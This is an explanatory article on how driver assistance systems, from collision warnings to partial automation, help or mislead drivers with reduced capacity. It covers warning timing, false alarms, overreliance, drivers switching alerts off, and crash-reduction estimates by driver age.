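# Driver assistance systems and drivers with reduced capacity: where warnings help and where drivers rely on them too much

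## What do driver assistance systems do, and what is reduced capacity?

Driver assistance systems are car features that warn the driver of danger, briefly brake or steer to avoid a crash, or steer and control speed for long stretches. The driver stays responsible throughout. Engineers often call these systems ADAS, short for advanced driver assistance systems. More than half the new models on sale in 2023 offered continuous steering and speed control, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a research body that American car insurers fund.

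Some drivers have reduced capacity, a lasting or temporary loss of the sight, hearing, thinking, movement or alertness that driving needs. An 80-year-old with glaucoma has reduced capacity, and so does a healthy 25-year-old nurse driving home after a night shift. Illness and sensory loss become more common with age, and the number of older drivers is growing. According to the American Geriatrics Society's *Clinician's Guide to Assessing and Counseling Older Drivers*, people aged 65 and over made up 19% of American licence holders in 2017 and will make up a quarter by 2050.

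### Three kinds of system

A warning system only alerts the driver. Forward collision warning uses sensors to detect slower or stationary vehicles ahead, and it tracks the car's own speed, the other vehicle's speed and the distance between them. When the gap becomes so short that a crash is imminent, the system sounds a tone, lights up a display or gives another signal. NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a consumer guide from the American road safety regulator, points out that the system does not brake for the driver. Lane departure warning works in a similar way, using a camera to follow the lane markings.

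An emergency intervention acts by itself, briefly, when a crash is close. The main example is automatic emergency braking, which brakes harder if the driver brakes too gently and applies the brakes if the driver does not brake at all, to stop the car or at least make the collision less severe.

Partial automation steers and controls speed continuously, but the driver must supervise it at all times because it cannot handle many routine road features. The driver switches it on, usually on a motorway, and it combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows the car to keep a set distance from the vehicle in front. Lane centering uses a camera to find the car's position between the lane markings and keeps making small steering corrections. Most such systems also monitor the driver in some way. One of the trials in IIHS's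 *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) used a 2020 Tesla with a sensor in the steering column that detected the pull of a hand on the wheel. If it detected none, the car showed an icon and a flashing light, then sounded alarms, and as a last resort slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of the feature for the rest of the trip.

There are other ways to sort these systems. *Experiences of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems amongst Older Drivers* (Burridge, Edwards and colleagues, 2020), a review for the British transport department, separates automatic systems, systems that warn and systems that only inform, such as satellite navigation. The National Safety Council's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* separates features that augment the driver from features that automate a task. Both schemes group brakes that act only in an emergency with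 features that may control the car for an hour. These are very different for a driver with reduced capacity, so it makes sense to keep them apart.

Engineers draw the same line. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard behind the industry's six levels of automation, covers only features that do part of the driving on a sustained basis. Warnings, automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance (a nudge of the steering when the car drifts) fall outside it, because a momentary intervention leaves the driver's role as it was. In the plain wording of NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, the levels come to roughly this:

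| Level | What the system does | What the person in the driver's seat does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or acts for a moment in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, continuously | Drives and monitors |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed, continuously | Drives and monitors |
| 3 | Handles all of the driving while it can operate | Stays available and takes over on request |
| 4 | Handles all of the driving within a limited service area | Rides |
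| 5 | Handles all of the driving on all roads, in all conditions | Rides |

Warning systems and emergency interventions are Level 0, and partial automation is Level 2. NHTSA's consumer guide gives lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, although the standard excludes it. A level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, so the same car is at Level 2 when lane centering and cruise control are both running and at Level 0 when the driver switches them off.

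Responsibility for driving passes from the person to the system between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", according to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). A robotaxi, which carries passengers around a limited area with no human driver, is at Level 4. Its passenger can be blind, drunk or asleep without making the ride more dangerous, but no driver assistance system makes this true of a driver.

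### What driving asks of a person, and what takes it away

Driving consists of four constantly repeated steps: noticing, judging, deciding and acting. Falkenstein, Karthaus and Brüne-Cohrs (2020), in *Age-Related Diseases and Driving Safety*, describe an interplay of perception, decision and reaction. The model in *A Comprehensive Survey of Driving Monitoring and Assistance Systems* (2019) also separates perceiving a thing from understanding what it means and where it will be in a moment. This distinction is useful because some illnesses impair understanding but not eyesight.

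Suppose a cyclist swings out from behind a parked van. The driver has to notice a shape at the edge of view, judge that it is a cyclist who will be in the lane in about two seconds, decide to brake rather than swerve because a lorry is coming the other way, and move a foot to the brake pedal and press hard enough. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres every second this takes.

Ordinary ageing slows people down. Older adults take about twice as long as younger ones to perceive, think and move, according to AAFP's *The Older Driver* (2020), a summary for American family doctors. This is consistent with their typical crashes, which the American Geriatrics Society describes as collisions at junctions, often on a left turn across traffic, in which the older driver didn't look enough or misjudged another car's speed and the space available.

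What a driver with vision loss fails to notice depends on which part of their vision is affected. Xu, Ehrlich and De Lott (2026) explain in *Visual Impairment and Driving in Older Adults* that drivers use central vision to read signs and signals and to identify hazards straight ahead. Macular degeneration destroys central vision. Peripheral vision, which normally spans about 160 degrees from side to side, lets drivers notice a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Glaucoma reduces this outer field, and a stroke can remove half of it at once. Cataract reduces contrast and adds glare, which makes someone in dark clothes hard to see against the road at night.

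Licensing authorities mostly test acuity, the ability to read sharp black letters on a chart, but acuity predicts crashes rather poorly. Xu and colleagues report that in one group of older drivers, many with eye disease, those with poor contrast sensitivity had up to 2.7 times the rate of at-fault crashes and near-crashes. Only three people in that group had impaired acuity.

Hearing loss also affects what drivers notice, since they can hear a siren or an engine before they see the vehicle, but the evidence on this is limited. In *The Association Between Hearing and Driving Performance Among Older Adults*, Marottoli, Doyle and Wallhagen (2025) tested 494 drivers over 70 and found that those who made more errors on a whisper test scored slightly worse on the road (rate ratio 1.03). Falkenstein and colleagues point out that people with hearing loss often drive more slowly and look around more,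 which may hide some of the harm.

Dementia mainly impairs judgment and decision-making. Even people with early Alzheimer's disease have difficulty shifting their attention, and drivers with the disease make wrong turns and get lost. In a meta-analysis of 32 studies cited by Falkenstein and colleagues, about 14% of people with very mild dementia and 33% with mild dementia failed a road test, compared with 1.6% of healthy people. People with frontotemporal dementia, a rarer type that affects behavior more than memory, tend to drive aggressively and take risks without seeing anything wrong with it. About 30% of Americans with Alzheimer's disease still drive, according to Alzheimer's Association figures in *Neurophysiological Characteristics Associated with Driving Abilities in Older Adults* (2026).

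Parkinson's disease causes tremor and stiffness, which affect how drivers act, but it also affects how they observe the road and make decisions. According to the review *Driving with a neurodegenerative disorder* (2017), drivers with Parkinson's check their mirrors and blind spots less than others and hesitate longer before a turn. The share of patients who failed a road test ranged from 12% to 56% in that review. The simulator study *Cognitive alterations related to driving performance in Parkinson's disease* (2025) found slower reactions and poorer spatial accuracy in patients whom standard cognitive tests could not distinguish from healthy people.

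A stroke can affect any of the steps, depending on which part of the brain it damages. One survivor may have a weak arm and leg, another may have lost half the visual field, and a third may no longer be able to attend to two things at once. Falkenstein and colleagues conclude that no general rule can determine who is fit to drive after a stroke.

Sleepiness slows all four steps, and they stop when the driver's eyes close. Falkenstein and colleagues attribute about a quarter of crashes on German motorways to drivers who briefly fell asleep. Alcohol slows reactions and impairs judgement, including the judgement of whether to drive. Distraction leaves the driver's abilities intact, but a driver looking at a phone can miss the brake lights ahead. IIHS's *Distracted driving* estimates that 5.8% of American drivers were using a phone at any given moment of the day in 2024.

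Sleepiness, alcohol and distraction are temporary and can affect anyone. Glaucoma and dementia are lasting, which gives a doctor or family time to plan. Several conditions are harder to classify as temporary or lasting. A cataract persists, but a surgeon can remove it. Parkinson's disease is permanent, but a patient's movement can go from good to almost none as a dose of medicine wears off, and some patients fall asleep without warning. A benzodiazepine sleeping pill can impair driving well into the next day.

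Age is a poor measure of reduced capacity. According to *Assessing Fitness-To-Drive among Older Drivers* (2020), the risk at older ages is "not about age itself, but about the physical changes due to aging". Those changes come at very different ages for different people. *Human-Centered Multi-Sensor Framework for Identifying Driving Patterns Associated with Cognitive Decline* (2026) reports that drivers over 65 have 27% fewer crashes per driver than middle-aged drivers, but 40% more fatal crashes. Neither figure measures how well they drive. Many older people drive less, which lowers the first figure, and their bodies are more fragile, which raises the second. The American Geriatrics Society puts the chance of dying in a crash at 3.2 times as high for people aged 70 and over as for those aged 35 to 54. Age still matters, since crashes per mile rise from about 70, but an average for an age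 group combines people whose abilities differ widely.

Many drivers with reduced capacity take their own precautions, such as staying at home after dark, which researchers call self-regulation. Self-regulation can only make up for losses the driver knows about, and side vision may shrink so slowly that a crash is the first sign of it.

### Help with driving, or a new job

A warning helps the driver notice a danger, but the driver still has to hear or see the signal, understand it, judge the danger, decide what to do and act in time. Automatic emergency braking carries out every step from detection to braking, even if the driver has noticed nothing, but it acts only briefly and only on dangers its sensors can recognise. With both systems, the person otherwise drives as usual.

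Partial automation changes the driver's job to supervision. The car does the routine steering and braking, while the driver watches the road and how the car is responding, judges whether the system can handle hazards such as roadworks ahead, and takes over within seconds if it can't. This requires steady attention through long uneventful periods, then a fast and correct response. Sleepiness, dementia and Parkinson's disease weaken these abilities. A car that steers might well help a stroke survivor whose only impairment is a weak arm, but for a survivor whose attention drifts, it removes an activity that helped them concentrate.

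Healthy drivers also find it hard to supervise these systems. IIHS warns that partial automation can create a false sense of security and bore people until they stop paying attention. Its crash studies found that warnings and emergency braking reduce crashes, but found little evidence that partial automation reduces them further. Under SAE International's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver and is neglecting it.

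Overreliance means trusting a system to handle what it cannot reliably handle, and so watching or preparing too little. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use automation, called it misuse and linked it to failures of monitoring. For example, a driver might eat a sandwich and read messages while the car steers, as if it could deal with anything on the road ahead. Older drivers worry about relying too much on these systems. Burridge and colleagues found no evidence that they do, but this is weak reassurance because most of the 23 studies in their review asked people for their opinions rather than observing their driving.

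Behavioural adaptation is a broader term for any change in how people drive that results from having a system and that its designers did not intend. One example is following the car in front more closely because of anti-lock brakes. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) found adaptation in some of the 29 volunteers they observed for four weeks in a Volvo with partial automation. In two of the three groups, distraction and hands-free driving with the system on became more likely in the second two weeks than in the first. The third group, nine people who drove a lot on highways, were distracted more than 30% of the time with the system on from the start. The groups were small, but all three paid less attention with the system than without it.

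The opposite failure is disuse, which means ignoring a system that would help or switching it off. Parasuraman and Riley traced it largely to false alarms. In a survey by the British consumer organisation Which?, 42% of drivers said they turned off lane-keep assist at least some of the time, half of them because they found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. Whether drivers leave an alert on seems to depend a lot on its form. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* reports that visual speed warnings were switched on in 71% of the cars researchers checked, and audible ones in only 14%.

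## How does a warning help, and when do drivers ignore it?

A forward collision warning helps when it makes a driver brake sooner than they would have without it. It does nothing for a driver who has already seen the hazard and has a foot on the brake, and little for one who hears it half a second too late.

### From detection to the brake pedal

A forward collision warning system calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance to an object ahead by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second, so it would reach a pedestrian standing 28 metres ahead in 2 seconds. If it were 28 metres behind a car doing 40 km/h, the time to collision would be 10 seconds, because the gap would close at only 10 km/h. The system alerts the driver when the time to collision falls to a threshold that the manufacturer has chosen. Navarro, Reynaud and colleagues (2023)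 define forward collision warnings this way in *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers’ Visual and Driving Behaviors*.

After a warning sounds, the car keeps travelling at the same speed until the driver responds and the brakes take effect. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and the warning sounds when a pedestrian is 28 metres ahead. Braking hard, at 7 m/s², the car needs 13.8 metres to stop. A driver who responds in 1.0 second travels 13.9 metres before braking and stops about 30 centimetres short of the pedestrian. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds travels 20.8 metres before braking, has about 7 metres left, and hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h.

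Half a second matters this much because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. A car braking from 50 km/h is still doing 35 km/h halfway through its braking distance.

To prevent the crash altogether, the alert must come while the time to collision is still at least the driver's response time plus the car's speed divided by twice its braking rate. At 50 km/h, the braking term is about 1.0 second.

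| Driver's response time | Distance needed to stop | Outcome if the alert comes at 28 m | Time to collision at which the alert must come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 27.7 m | Stops just short | 2.0 s |
| 1.5 s | 34.6 m | Hits at about 35 km/h | 2.5 s |
| 2.0 s | 41.6 m | Hits at almost 50 km/h | 3.0 s |
| 2.5 s | 48.5 m | Hits at 50 km/h, before braking | 3.5 s |

If older adults take about twice as long as younger ones to respond, as AAFP reports, then an alert timed just early enough for a young driver to stop leaves an older driver hitting the pedestrian at nearly full speed. Higher speeds also require earlier alerts. At 100 km/h, the time needed for braking doubles to 2.0 seconds, so even a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds needs an alert 3.5 seconds before reaching the pedestrian.

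Automatic emergency braking doesn't have to wait for the driver to respond, so at 50 km/h it could in principle start as late as about 1 second before impact. Many cars already combine it with a warning, and an American rule from 2024 requires nearly all new light vehicles to have both by September 2029, according to IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance*.

Engineers can also try to give drivers more time by improving prediction. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) describes an algorithm that gives drivers 2.8 seconds of warning on average, compared with 2.1 for an improved time-to-collision rule. In 95% of dangerous situations it gives at least 1.8 seconds, which the paper considers sufficient because the average driver reacts in 1.5. But 1.8 seconds is too short. With that much warning of a stationary pedestrian,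 an average driver travelling at 50 km/h would have about 4 metres left to brake after reacting, and would hit the pedestrian at about 42 km/h.

### The price of an earlier alert

The remedy of warning everyone at 3.5 seconds would also produce unnecessary warnings, because a lot can change in that time. A pedestrian at normal walking pace covers nearly 5 metres in 3.5 seconds, more than the width of a lane, so the system has to predict whether people still on the pavement will step into the road, and most of them will stop at the kerb. A car that is slowing ahead may turn off, and the driver may already have seen the hazard and be about to brake.

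*Hazard warning modalities and timing thresholds for older drivers with impaired vision* (Xu and Bowers, 2024) reports that older drivers with normal vision set off a 3.5-second warning 37% of the time in a simulator, and a 2-second warning 6% of the time. With the 2-second threshold, they had nearly always dealt with the hazard before a warning was due. The earlier warnings were useful, however, for drivers with impaired vision.

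Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe this trade-off. When a system must decide from uncertain evidence whether a danger is real, there are four possible outcomes: it alerts to a real conflict (a hit), fails to alert to one (a miss), alerts when there is no conflict (a false alarm) or correctly gives no alert (a correct rejection). Setting the threshold to alert earlier produces more hits and more false alarms, while setting it later produces fewer of both. Only better sensing or better prediction can reduce misses and false alarms together.

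*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured the trade-off between catching collisions and raising false alarms in software that monitors self-driving cars. The best monitor caught 34% to 54% of collision episodes, depending on the driving software, when its threshold allowed one false alarm every two minutes. It caught 71% to 84% when allowed one every 30 seconds. The planned paths in this test led to a collision every 26 to 45 seconds, so these rates don't apply to a family car, though a similar trade-off probably does.

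Conflicts are rare on real roads, so even a system that makes few errors can give mostly false alerts. If one episode in 1,000 is a real conflict, 100,000 episodes include 100 real conflicts and 99,900 safe episodes. A system that catches 95% of real conflicts and sounds in only 1% of safe episodes would then give 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about 9% of its 1,094 alerts would be real.

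Even if the system caught every conflict, only about 9% of its alerts would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%. A maker who wants drivers to believe the alerts therefore has a strong reason to make the system warn late, but drivers who react slowly need earlier warnings. The same arithmetic applies to alerts about the driver's own state, such as drowsiness warnings.

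The 9% is an illustration, and real systems can do better. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) cites an American field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with an active collision warning. They got about one alert per 100 miles, and a little under half were false. A separate computer analysis of four algorithms found false alarm rates from 14.5% to 74.6%, depending on the algorithm and the type of crash.

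The definition of a false alarm also matters. Lees and Lee use the term for an alert that makes no sense to the driver, such as a tone on an empty road caused by sensor noise. They call an alarm unnecessary if it has a visible cause, such as a car parking ahead, but the driver doesn't need it. Signal detection theory puts both in the same category. Lees and Lee used a simulator to test whether drivers also treat them the same, with 64 people aged 20 to 35. Some had an accurate system, some had none, and two groups had systems in which only 5 of 17 alerts were justified. In one of these two groups the other 12 alerts came at random, and in the other they came with harmless traffic events that the driver could see.

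The random alarms reduced drivers' trust and their willingness to respond. The unnecessary alarms increased trust and made drivers more inclined to respond at later events, presumably because they showed what the system could detect. Each group had only 16 people, all young, but *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers*, a review of earlier studies, reports that older drivers were also more forgiving of a false alarm when they understood its cause. Drivers may therefore tolerate a low share of real alerts over a simulator drive if the other alerts make sense to them. However, Lees and Lee expected frequent unnecessary alarms to annoy people.

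### Responding to alerts and relying on silence

Drivers can trust a warning system in two ways, which Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, called compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the alert sounds, while reliance means taking no precautions as long as it doesn't.

In the worked example, a driver who brakes at every alert does so unnecessarily about ten times for each real conflict. Silence is correct far more often. The system stays silent in about 98,900 episodes, and only 5 of them, or about one in 20,000, are real conflicts. But this is nearly all because conflicts are rare. Even with the sensor unplugged, silence would be correct 99.9% of the time, and a driver could go a long time without noticing the fault.

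*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) discusses earlier experiments in which false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. The result for misses fits the theory, but false alarms should in theory lower only compliance, since they don't make silence any less trustworthy.

Those experiments used systems that made just one kind of error, so Wiczorek and colleagues tried systems that made both. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids, and before each grid a red or green cue indicated whether the 3 was there. For two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. The group whose red cues were right 95% of the time relied on green, but the group whose red cues were right only 75% of the time did not rely on green at all. Making the green cues less accurate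 had no effect on how students responded to red.

The researchers offer two possible reasons. People may remember false alarms better than missed warnings, or they may fear a miss so much that any sign of trouble puts them on guard. The task, which used blurred digits, was very different from driving. The 3 was present in half the grids, and students learned after each one whether they had been right. Drivers rarely find out about a miss unless they crash.

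If the pattern does hold in cars, false alarms help in one way, because a driver who distrusts the system keeps watching the road. False alarms don't stop people from responding to alerts either. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students only partly adjusted their responses to how valid a warning was, and they kept responding to invalid warnings until the end of the experiment. A driver with a poor system may therefore keep reacting to alerts they no longer believe.

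When a system misses something, the danger is greatest for a driver who has stopped checking. Misses are unusually easy to study in lane keeping assist, because many cars show on the dashboard whether the system detects the lane markings. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared that display with the readings of an independent camera system on the same windscreen. The comparison used 39,800 seconds of driving from a collection of difficult stretches, in 13 models by Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda.

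The display showed "not detected" in only an estimated 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. In half of the episodes in which the independent camera had low confidence for 2 seconds or more, the display never changed. That share was 50% for Toyota, 54% for Hyundai and 10% for Honda. When the display did change, it usually did so at once. It also gave many false alarms, since the markings were hard to perceive only 30% of the time when it showed "not detected".

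Yang and colleagues looked at moments when the display read "detected", the independent camera's confidence was low and the driver was leaving the steering to the car. Over the next 3 seconds, the car's position in its lane varied about 60% more than when the display and camera agreed. The danger is limited because drivers were steering for themselves in 78% of the seconds with a wrongly reassuring display. The estimate also depends heavily on the independent camera, because outsiders can't observe what a maker's own system detects, and the good result for Honda comes from a single model. Still, the icon stays the same through half of the periods of poor detection, so drivers who take it at face value can be misled.

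### Sound, light and vibration

A warning light only works if the driver looks at it. A sound can alert a driver who is looking at a phone, if they can hear it, but the passengers hear it too. Vibration in the seat or steering wheel alerts only the driver and doesn't depend on sight or hearing.

Combining warning signals seems to work best in an emergency. In the simulator study *Evaluation of Multimodal and Multi-Staged Alerting Strategies for Forward Collision Warning Systems*, drivers reacted fastest when they received several signals at once, and the combination didn't disturb their steering or add to their visual load.

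Some systems also warn in stages to get around the timing problem. The system in the simulator experiment *Forward Collision Warning* (2016) flashed a red bar just below the driver's line of sight at 4 seconds to collision and sounded a tone only at 2 seconds. This gives slow drivers an early hint and lets quick drivers deal with the hazard before the tone sounds. *Evaluation of Multimodal and Multi-Staged Alerting Strategies* found that staged warnings did better than single ones on objective measures, including how well drivers followed the car ahead, but drivers trusted them less and rated the experience worse. This may be because the early stage goes off in more situations that resolve on their own.

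For everyday warnings, the driver's patience matters as much as reaction time. A loud tone for drifting over a line or driving 2 mph over the limit sounds more urgent than the situation feels, which annoys drivers. In a large field test of General Motors cars, drivers who could choose their lane departure alert preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one. They also kept the system on twice as much as drivers whose cars could only beep.

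### What drivers switch off

Drivers used to switch off lane departure warnings more often than collision warnings. Lane departure warnings sound far more often in normal driving, partly because so many drivers change lanes without indicating. In 2016, IIHS researchers looked at cars that owners had brought in for service around Washington, DC, and found lane departure systems turned on in 51% of them and front crash prevention turned on in 93%.

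In *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) repeated the study in 2023 with 2,384 cars from six makers. This time the lane systems were on in 87% of the cars, though the rate varied widely between makers.

| Maker | Form of the lane alert | Where the driver switches it off | Lane system on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | Vibration or sound, as the driver chooses | Button or menu | 99% |
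| Volvo | Vibration | Button or menu | 93% |
| Ford | Vibration | Button | 78% |
| Honda | Vibration, then sound | Button or menu | 75% |
| Hyundai | Sound | Button | 63% |
| Kia | Sound | Button | 56% |

Drivers are least likely to leave the system on in cars from the two makers whose warnings rely on sound. Ford is a useful comparison because its drivers can also turn the system off with one press of a button, yet more of them leave it on. But the cars and their software differ, and only 41 of the cars were Kias.

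Cox and colleagues point to two other changes. Slightly more than half of the cars now have the switch in a settings menu, and those systems were 15% more likely to be on, after allowing for maker, mileage and other factors. Nearly all the cars (99%, up from 44%) can also steer back into the lane. Most drivers seem happy with that, since 76% had the steering function on. Ford owners were the exception, as 42% kept the warning on but turned off the steering. Only 22 cars in the sample had just a warning, and 13 of those had it on.

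The share of cars with the system switched on rose from 51% to 87%, partly because Mazda and Volvo made up 60% of the newer sample. But the share also rose within Ford, Honda and Volvo, so the mix of cars doesn't explain all of it. The rise doesn't contradict the Which? survey, in which many British drivers said they sometimes turned lane-keep assist off. Each car was checked only at a service desk, so it could be recorded as "on" even if its owner switches the system off on every narrow country road. The sample was also mostly city drivers.

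Age made no significant difference to any of this. That is mildly reassuring about older drivers, who had complained in earlier studies that alerts were distracting. But the oldest age band was "55 and older", and the researchers took ages from insurance records without knowing who had been driving. The figures can't show how an 80-year-old with early dementia uses the settings menu, or whether they know it exists.

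Factory settings may explain some of what looks like driver preference. The same study found that audible speed alerts were turned on in few of the cars that had them, and in only 2% of the Mazdas. According to the manual for one 2017 Mazda, the car came with the speed warning off, so the owner would have had to find the setting and turn it on. Acceptance also depends on how far over the limit the alert sounds. In an earlier survey, 80% of American drivers said they would accept a sound at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 mph over.

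### Two warnings at once

Most cars with one warning have several, and a driver who copes well with one might not cope with more. In research on younger and middle-aged drivers, forward collision warning made them leave a longer gap to the car in front, but the gain shrank when they also had lane departure warning, probably because they paid more attention to the lane alerts.

In *Aging* (2020), Dustin Souders, a doctoral student of the psychologist Neil Charness, reported a test in which 128 older drivers used a simulator for about 25 minutes with forward collision warning, lane departure warning or both. Combining the warnings did no measurable harm. The groups didn't differ significantly in headway (the gap to the car in front) or in how drivers rated their own workload. Drivers with forward collision warning had a significantly longer time to collision as they approached the critical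 event near the end, which gave them more time to react.

The lane departure results are less clear. The system didn't reduce the standard deviation of lane position, which measures how much a car weaves, but Charness (2019) wrote in *Will driver-assistance technology help prevent accidents?* that the lane alerts made drivers better centred. Both could be true, since a driver can move closer to the middle of the lane and still weave as much.

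Charness also explains that headway didn't change because the older drivers were already keeping a safe distance, so the forward collision warning hardly ever went off. This makes the workload result less reassuring, because having two systems is no great burden if one is almost always silent. Someone whose slower reactions or poorer judgement of distance set off both alerts several times a trip would have more to deal with, and 25 minutes in a simulator is too short to show whether that person would get used to the alerts or turn them off.

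## Do these systems prevent crashes for older drivers?

Automatic emergency braking prevents crashes for drivers of all ages, but a smaller share of them for older drivers. In American data, it appears to prevent about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and about a third when the driver is 75 or older. Pedestrian braking and lane assistance are much less effective for drivers of any age, and the evidence on how their effectiveness varies with age is weak.

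Most of this evidence comes from PARTS, a partnership that NHTSA and a group of carmakers set up in 2018. The carmakers report which systems each car had when it left the factory, and police reports show which cars crashed. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, matches and analyses the two sets of data. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the federal government pays for all of this, but the partners decide by consensus, so the carmakers have a say in what PARTS studies. PARTS has still published unflattering results, for example that emergency braking made no significant difference in the heaviest pickup trucks. It keeps the makers anonymous, though, so older drivers can't use its results to decide which car to buy.

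### Measuring crashes without knowing the mileage

To find out whether a system prevents crashes, researchers would ideally compare crashes per mile. But police reports don't record how far a car has travelled, and crash counts alone would make people who drive little look safe.

PARTS gets around this with a method called quasi-induced exposure, which compares two kinds of crash. In one, the car runs into the vehicle ahead, and PARTS calls it the striking car. In the other, someone else runs into it from behind, and it is the struck car. Emergency braking should make the first kind rarer. It should have little effect on the second, which depends mainly on the driver behind and happens more often to cars that are on the road more. The number of struck cars can therefore stand in for the amount of driving. The calculation is:

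effectiveness = 1 − (equipped striking ÷ equipped struck) ÷ (unequipped striking ÷ unequipped struck)

The fraction after the minus sign is an odds ratio. A value of 1 means the system makes no difference, a value below 1 means it prevents crashes, and a value above 1 would mean it causes them.

PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) applied this to nine makers' cars and to police reports from 16 states. These are the raw counts for emergency braking:

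| | Striking cars | Struck cars | Striking ÷ struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| With emergency braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Without it | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The unadjusted odds ratio of 0.42 implies a 58% reduction, but cars with emergency braking also tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less for other reasons. PARTS used a regression to adjust for model year, vehicle type, driver age and sex, weather, speed limit and several other factors. Too few cars built from 2020 on lacked the system for a fair comparison, so the researchers used older unequipped cars to estimate how much each model year improves without it, and subtracted that improvement. The adjusted estimate is a 49% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%.

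Quasi-induced exposure would overstate the system's benefit if cars that brake by themselves were hit from behind more often, because that would add struck cars to the equipped group. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment* (2025) instead used the actual mileage of individual cars in two vehicle classes. It estimated a 50% reduction, against 48% from quasi-induced exposure, so any such bias is probably small. However, quasi-induced exposure compares crashes for a given amount of driving, so it can't show whether people drive more because they feel safer with the system.

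### The benefit at different ages

The January 2025 analysis found that emergency braking was less effective for older drivers. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) gives the estimates for each age group:

| Driver's age | Reduction in crashes with the vehicle ahead |
|---|---|
| Under 25 | 52.3% |
| 25–64 | 49.7% |
| 65–74 | 42.4% |
| 75 and over | 35.3% |

For every 100 of these crashes that drivers aged 75 and over would have without the system, they would have about 65 with it. For drivers under 25, the number would fall from 100 to about 48.

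Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an IIHS affiliate, compared claims for cars with and without crash avoidance features. According to The Car Guide's *Young Drivers Benefit the Most From Crash Avoidance Tech, Study Finds*, claims generally fell more for drivers under 25 than for those aged 25 to 64 or 65 and over. The claims data are useful support because insurers' records and police reports have different flaws, although the comparison also covers features other than braking.

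The evidence is less clear for crashes that hurt someone. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) estimated that emergency braking reduces crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%, and those with serious or fatal injuries by 41.8%. It didn't detect a difference by driver age at either level of severity. But the injury analysis included only about 46,000 striking cars, compared with 583,000 in the analysis of all crashes, and PARTS used a strict test that can miss real differences. The study did find that emergency braking prevented a smaller share of injury crashes when someone over 65 was in the car.

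One possible reason is that older people are more easily injured. Emergency braking often slows the car without preventing the crash. At the lower speed, a 30-year-old might be unhurt, so the crash wouldn't be counted in the injury figures, while an 80-year-old might break a rib. PARTS cautions that other differences between cars with and without older occupants could also explain the result.

### What "overrepresented" means

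In the August 2026 study, researchers instead started with 495,253 striking cars and checked which had emergency braking. They tested whether the share with the system varied with the driver's age, the light, the weather, the road surface, curves, junctions and the number of lanes. It varied with all seven, and by far the most with age. They then compared these shares with those among struck cars. The study used the same cars and states as the 2025 analysis, so it adds detail but does not independently confirm the earlier results.

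PARTS concluded that cars with emergency braking were "overrepresented" in older drivers' crashes. Among drivers 75 and over, 31.5% of striking cars had the system, compared with about 21% across all ages. Data on the struck cars indicate that this is not because the system makes older drivers crash.

In this data set, older drivers' cars are more likely to have emergency braking. Among struck cars, 44.5% of those with drivers aged 75 and over had it, compared with 38% across all ages. If the system made no difference, it would be equally common in striking and struck cars. Only 31.5% of the striking cars with drivers aged 75 and over had it, so it must be preventing crashes for these drivers too.

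The same shares give a rough odds ratio for each age group. For drivers aged 75 and over, the odds that a striking car has the system are 31.5 to 68.5, or 0.46. For struck cars, they are 44.5 to 55.5, or 0.80. Dividing 0.46 by 0.80 gives an odds ratio of 0.57, a reduction of 43%.

| Driver's age | Striking cars with the system | Struck cars with the system | Unadjusted odds ratio | Unadjusted reduction |
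|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–24 | 17.8% | 34.3% | 0.41 | 59% |
| 25–34 | 18.5% | 35.4% | 0.41 | 59% |
| 35–54 | 21.8% | 38.5% | 0.45 | 55% |
| 55–64 | 23.3% | 38.8% | 0.48 | 52% |
| 65–74 | 27.1% | 42.6% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 75 and over | 31.5% | 44.5% | 0.57 | 43% |

These reductions overstate the benefit because they don't adjust for newer cars being safer in other ways. The 2025 estimates do, so they measure the benefit better. But the gap between the youngest and oldest drivers is about the same in both, at 16 points here and 17 in the 2025 estimates.

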